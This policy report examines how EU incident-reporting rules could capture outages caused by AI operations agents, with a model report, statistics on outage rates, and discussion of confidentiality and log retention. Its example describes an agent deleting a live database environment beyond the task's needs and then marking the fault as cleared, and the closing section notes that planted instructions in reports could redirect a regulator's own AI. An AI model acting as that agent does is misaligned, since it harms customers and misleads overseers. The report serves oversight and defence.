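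The sequence of actions can be a short timeline in plain language, because raw logs are often hard to interpret. For example, a log may show where on a web page an agent clicked, when the reader needs to know that it clicked "approve". The operator should also check that the times recorded by different systems match, because their clocks can differ by enough to make two events appear in the wrong order.

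Reports should also cover how people noticed the failure and how the agent stopped. The time between the first harmful command and the first human response is a measure of the operator's monitoring. The agent may have obeyed an instruction to stop, lost its credentials, or finished the job without anyone stopping it.

Finally, the authority needs to know what the operator changed after the outage. If a similar outage follows, the authority can then tell whether the remedy failed or the operator never applied it.

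The full logs should stay with the operator unless an investigator requests them. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the complete ones available. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives a longer list, including the model's full written reasoning and the authentication tokens the agent used, but does not settle which items should be mandatory. A report should identify an authentication token without reproducing it, since a working token is as sensitive as a password.

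### The EU's draft form and the OECD's framework

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft of the form that makers of high-risk AI systems would file. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, selected from 88 candidates, that the OECD offers as a shared basis for national schemes. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

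| Item | EU draft form | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Product name, model and software version; no separate field for the AI model inside the product | Name and version, optional |
| Task given | Only the system's intended purpose | Only a general type of task, optional |
| Permissions held | No field | No field |
| Approvals required and given | No field | No field; highest level of autonomy, optional |
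| Sequence of actions | Only in the general description | Only in the general description; steps to reproduce the incident, optional |
| How and when people noticed | Date and time of detection, but not how | No field; date the incident first occurred, optional |
| How the agent was stopped | No specific field; remedial actions | "Ceasing" is one kind of action taken, optional |
| Changes made afterwards | Corrective and preventive actions; whether the maker reviewed its risk assessment | Prevention, mitigation and remediation, optional |

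Neither has a field for permissions or approvals, which are central to the dispute over Kiro.

The Commission's form appears to be adapted from one for physical products. It has spaces for a serial number, a lot number and the date the "manufacturer" became aware of the incident. A vendor could enter its own product under "model" without naming the language model inside it. The form also records the incident's dates but not its times, so it doesn't distinguish a 13-minute outage from a 13-hour one on the same day unless the description gives the length.

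The task field is the OECD framework's weakest for agents because its options are broad types such as recognition, forecasting and content generation. An operations agent might come under planning, but an investigator could not tell from that label that somebody had asked it to clear a storage fault. The autonomy field records the most independence a system can have. An agent that can act alone may have been waiting for approval at each step on the day of the outage, so *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists autonomy by design and autonomy in practice separately.

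The framework has an advantage over most outage forms because its mandatory question about the AI system's link to the incident accepts more than one answer. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and "failure to act". Amazon could have chosen both "human error" and "contributing factor" for the Kiro incident. "Failure to act" would cover an agent that detected a developing fault and did nothing, which falls outside the definition of an agent-caused outage.

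The gaps are partly deliberate. Anyone can submit a report under the OECD framework, including people who know only some of the facts, and many compulsory technical questions would exclude many such people. Perset and colleagues expect national authorities to make more criteria mandatory where that suits them. Both documents also have to cover incidents as different as a biased hiring tool and a faulty medical device, for which most questions about agents would be irrelevant.

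A one-page annex, completed only by filers who said that an agent was involved, would solve this. Regulators could attach the same page to the NIS2 and DORA forms. The Commission wants its AI reporting to match the OECD's framework, according to its notice on the draft, but that framework omits permissions and approvals, so an exact match would leave them out of the Commission's reporting too.

### A model report

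The table shows what the cloud provider could file after the first example outage. The clock times, the names and the nature of the fault are invented to complete the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service and effect | Managed databases; 16,000 of 400,000 EU users (4%) with degraded or no service; direct loss of EUR 300,000 |
| Duration | Monday 09:00 to 22:00 (13 hours) |
| Agent | In-house operations agent, release 2.7 |
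| Model | "Model A", version 4.1, from an outside developer |
| Task, as given | "Clear the storage fault on cluster 12." Issued by an automatic alert |
| Permissions held | Read, restart, change settings, delete and create environments |
| Permissions the task needed | Read, restart, change settings |
| Approvals | Required: none for repairs. Given: none |
| Sequence | 08:44 agent starts work. 08:52 restarts storage; fault remains. 09:00 deletes the live environment. 09:12 finishes building an empty replacement and marks the fault as cleared |
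| How people noticed | 09:05, a bank telephoned. No internal alarm |
| How people stopped the agent | 09:25, an engineer revoked its credentials. It had already finished |
| Recovery | Engineers restored data from backups: the bank's database by 11:30, the rest by 22:00 |
| Agent's role | Started the outage. The original fault had not affected customers |
| Changes made | Delete permission removed; a second person must approve any deletion of live data; developer informed on Tuesday |
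| Earlier similar outages | None known |
| Not yet known | Why the agent chose to delete; whether other operators have seen this |
| Evidence kept | Command log, agent's instructions, model's written reasoning |

An engineer with good logs could complete most of this in an hour or two. The entry on monitoring is probably the most embarrassing for the provider, which learned of the outage from a customer when its own agent had already marked the fault as cleared. The provider could leave this out of an outage form that covered only effects and a root cause.

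The report shows that the model, the permissions and the missing approval rule all contributed, without singling out one as the "real" cause. Four months later, the report on the second outage would cite this one under "earlier similar outages", even if the two appeared to have different root causes.

### Where the report goes

NIS2 reports go to cyber authorities, and DORA reports go to financial supervisors. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems report to market surveillance authorities, and developers of the most powerful models report to the AI Office. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes an exception for companies that build both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. They report to the AI Office in both roles.

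A cyber authority may never pass an outage report to any of these AI authorities. It may not know that an agent was involved, since the report doesn't have to mention one. Even if the report does mention an agent, the incident will usually fall short of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so the AI authority will have no open case to add the report to. NIS2 also doesn't name the AI authorities as recipients, because it dates from 2022, two years before the AI Act.

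Under the Commission's draft guidance, a financial firm must file an additional AI Act report on an AI incident only if the incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A bank whose own agent stopped payments for 180,000 people would report the outage to its financial supervisor, and the AI authority would learn of it only if the supervisor chose to share the report.

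The Commission's draft AI form has a space to list other authorities that have already received a report of the same incident, and the law involved. This helps an AI authority find the matching outage report. A cyber authority also needs a way to link its outage reports to AI oversight. A rule could require the cyber authority to forward the annex on agents to the AI Office within a few days, without the customer details and network information in the rest of the report.

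### The EU's planned entry points

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for cyber incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. ENISA would build the portal. A company would file once, and the portal would send the information to each authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many".

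The plan did not include AI Act reports. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws affected as NIS2, DORA, the data protection law GDPR, and the laws on critical entities, electronic identification and the security of digital products. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for adding the AI Act and using one harmonised template for all the laws.

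France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal itself in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies trust their national response teams, which help them during incidents as well as receiving their reports. They also warned that a single store of sensitive reports from 27 countries would attract attackers. CENTR, which represents national domain name registries, was also concerned about relations between operators and authorities. The Commission had already told member states in February that the portal could work without storing reports centrally and could connect to existing national platforms.

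The objections largely succeeded. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) describes a compromise text from June that gave each country its own entry point, with free, optional software from ENISA. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had adopted this approach in their negotiating position on 21 October, along with a central EU website to tell companies where to report. None of this is law yet, as The Brussels Times reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position.

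It remains unclear whether AI Act incident reports would go through the entry points. The June draft of the member states' mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists the AI Act among the laws it would amend, but the amendment could concern something else, such as the use of personal data.

Either version would change little for the example outage. The provider would still have no duty to report, because the proposal concerns where companies send reports. The bank might send one report instead of several. An AI authority would receive a copy only if the law named it as a recipient and the template showed that an agent was involved.

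The template may be easier to change than the law. On 26 May 2026, EU governments, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common NIS2 templates, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* reports that the Commission plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act, a detailed rule it can adopt without reopening the directive. That act would be a good place to add the question about agents. Even with common templates, companies must still deal with several notifications and national portals, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates*.

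### Finding a shared fault and getting it fixed

Suppose an authority receives three reports in six weeks, from the cloud provider, a hospital and a payment firm. In each case, an agent running version 4.1 of the same model deleted a live environment after a repair stalled, a pattern no single operator could see.

The authority should first check how widely operators use the model. If it runs 60% of all operations agents, three unrelated outages would all involve it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If it runs 10% of them, the chance falls to one in a thousand. The details the three cases share also matter, because the same unusual action in the same situation is stronger evidence of a common cause than the same model name.

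A warning to other operators does not need to wait for proof. It can describe the situation and the action, and recommend a precaution such as suspending agents' permission to delete live systems, without naming the companies that reported. If the pattern turns out to be a coincidence, operators will have spent a few days approving deletions by hand, which is much less harmful than another 13-hour outage.

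The next step is to ask the developer for a fix. To reproduce the fault, the developer needs the exact version, the task, the agent's instructions and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a record of changes to each version, which could show that the behaviour began with a recent update. For severe cases, they propose giving outside investigators secure access to the model.

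At this stage, the national cyber authority may need help from the AI Office. The authority can question the cloud provider, but the AI Office supervises the developers of the most powerful models and can demand information from them. This is the strongest practical reason for the two to share reports.

Removing the agent's permission to delete is good advice for operators, and a developer may offer it in reply, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a fault. The authority can test this by recreating the incident. Testers build a copy of a database service, create a fault that resists repair, give the agent permission to delete, and count how often it destroys live data. If version 4.1 does so in 8 of 100 runs and the corrected version in none, the fix has probably worked. But zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a model that handles thousands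 of stalled repairs would need many more runs.

Developers could then run the test before each release, and standards bodies could use the same reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes two relevant international standards. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to keep an AI system controllable from outside, and ISO/IEC 42105, a final draft, covers human oversight. Reports that record how people stopped an agent and how long it took would show whether such controls work during a real outage.

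### Why totals need a denominator

Authorities can also publish totals, but a count of outages alone is easy to misread. Suppose operators report the following for one year.

| Who made the change | Changes | Outages | Outages per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 40,000 | 12 | 0.03% |
| People | 60,000 | 30 | 0.05% |

People caused two and a half times as many outages as agents, but they also made more changes, so their outage rate was about 1.7 times as high. Accounting for the number of changes matters even more for trends. If agents made 200,000 changes the next year at the same outage rate, they would cause 60 outages. A journalist could accurately report a fivefold rise, even though each change was as safe as before.

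The rates do not prove that agents are safer. With so few outages, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time if the two groups were equally reliable. The groups may also do different work, since operators will probably give agents the routine jobs first and keep the dangerous ones for engineers. The next table divides the same outages by the difficulty of the change.

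| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 6 outages in 36,000 (0.017%) | 3 outages in 30,000 (0.010%) |
| Risky changes | 6 outages in 4,000 (0.150%) | 27 outages in 30,000 (0.090%) |
| All changes | 12 outages in 40,000 (0.030%) | 30 outages in 60,000 (0.050%) |

In this version, agents do worse on both kinds of work but still have the better overall rate, because 90% of their changes are routine. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An authority that published only the bottom row would encourage operators to give agents risky changes, the kind of work on which their record is worst.

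Operators would also have to count changes by agents and engineers in the same way. An agent may split a repair into ten small commands where an engineer makes one large edit, which would make the agent's outage rate per change look ten times better for the same work. Counting completed tasks would be fairer than counting commands. Totals should also include the harm done, since 12 long outages can hurt users more than 30 short ones.

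Large operators could report the denominator for outage rates once a year instead of in each incident report. Their annual return would give the number of tasks completed by agents, people and scripts, divided into a few levels of risk, and the authority would combine it with the incident reports. The authority could exempt small operators, as long as it also left their outages out of the published rates.

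### Confidentiality and lawsuits

A detailed report would help an attacker because it describes what an agent can reach and which safeguards are missing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone might attack a company purely to force it to disclose confidential information in the report that follows. It proposes deciding what evidence a company keeps separately from what information it discloses.

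Publishing only totals reduces the risk but does not remove it. If a table shows one agent-caused outage at a domain name registry in a small country, everybody in the industry will know which registry it was. A rival could also submit fake reports and compare them with the published totals to work out what the other reports contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* therefore suggests using little narrative text and standard categories that are each broad enough to contain a fair number of reports.

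Removing the narrative would protect companies but would also remove the sequence of actions, which is the most useful part for other engineers. Giving each audience a different version can meet both aims. The authority would receive the full report, and the public categories and totals. Other operators could get a rewritten account without identifying details. EU aviation law similarly requires authorities to remove identities from reports.

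There is little evidence on how secrecy affects reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites under-reporting connected with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of fears about exposing intellectual property, and gives aviation as the counterexample. Neither case is much like that of a cloud provider explaining an outage. Wei and Heim treat the anonymity of reporters and what the authority does after a report as separate design choices, so a mandatory scheme can still promise confidentiality.

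A report that is kept confidential from the public can still be used in court. The Commission's draft AI form ends by stating that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. As with a NIS2 notification, a claimant could still use the facts in the report. The line "Approvals: required: none", for example, would greatly help the case of a bank suing the example provider.

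Legislators could bar the use of the report in civil claims but leave the underlying logs available through the courts as usual. Customers could still use the logs as evidence, and engineers could explain the outage honestly without their explanation being used against their employer in a civil claim. No study has shown that this makes reports about agents more candid, so it would make sense to introduce the rule for a fixed period and compare the reports with the logs.

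A report written for a court also differs from one written for learning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes that legal evidence has to meet stricter standards than documentation does. Asking an engineer to meet those standards within 72 hours would delay the warning to other operators. The operator can preserve the evidence and let lawyers examine it later.

### How long to keep the logs

The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The agent in the example is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the rule would probably not cover it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the rule also does not explicitly require the logs to include the agent's use of tools or the instructions it received from others.

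Six months is too short for the EU's own rules on repeated outages. Outages up to six months apart can count together, and a NIS2 provider checks for them only once a quarter, so almost nine months may pass after the first outage before the provider compares the two. A minimum of nine months would cover that gap, and a year would leave some time to investigate.

The model's inputs and outputs are more likely to disappear, because the developer may delete them after 30 days. Developers can keep them longer. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept records of detected usage policy violations for up to two years. They recommend a default storage period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage from the start where agents do riskier work. An operator could trigger the extension by notifying the developer as soon as it suspects that an agent caused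 an outage.

Storing records for longer means keeping large volumes of agent-produced text, some of it containing personal data that EU law requires companies to minimise. Operators could keep full records only for agents that can change live systems. Agents should not be able to edit their own records, because their edits could make the report wrong even if nobody intends to deceive the authority.

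### Whether regulators can cope

The best available figures on capacity cover the cost of receiving reports and come from the European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presentation to member states on the original single portal.

| | Initial cost | Staff to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Single EU portal, run by ENISA | EUR 6 million, plus EUR 500,000 for each additional law | 8 |
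| One national platform | EUR 150,000 to EUR 1.5 million, possibly more | 2 to 4 |

If all 27 countries built their own platforms, they would need 54 to 108 staff to maintain them, compared with 8 for the portal. ENISA's free software could reduce the difference, and some countries already have platforms. The Commission favoured the portal, so it had a reason to stress the savings. Still, adding the AI Act to a central portal would have cost only about EUR 500,000.

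These figures do not include the staff needed to read the reports. Authorities might need few of them at first. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. If agents were involved in 5% of a similar total, authorities would receive about 170 reports a year. At two working days per report, that is about a year and a half of work for one analyst. A duty that covered small outages could multiply the number of reports many times, but nobody has the data to estimate by how much.

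Authorities may lack expertise more than time. Someone has to recognise that "automated remediation error" in one report and "AI agent" in another describe the same behaviour, and then discuss it with the developer in technical detail. Having 27 cyber authorities build this expertise separately would be wasteful. They could instead send the annexes to a small shared team at the AI Office or ENISA. The team would look for patterns and send warnings back for the national authorities to distribute.

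The team could use AI to sort and compare reports, but a report may quote the text that an agent was reading when it failed. If an attacker planted instructions in that text, the regulator's own AI system would read them too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that attackers could leak information by exploiting agents used to file or analyse reports. A system that reads reports should therefore have no permission to send messages or change records, and a person should approve any warning before it goes out.
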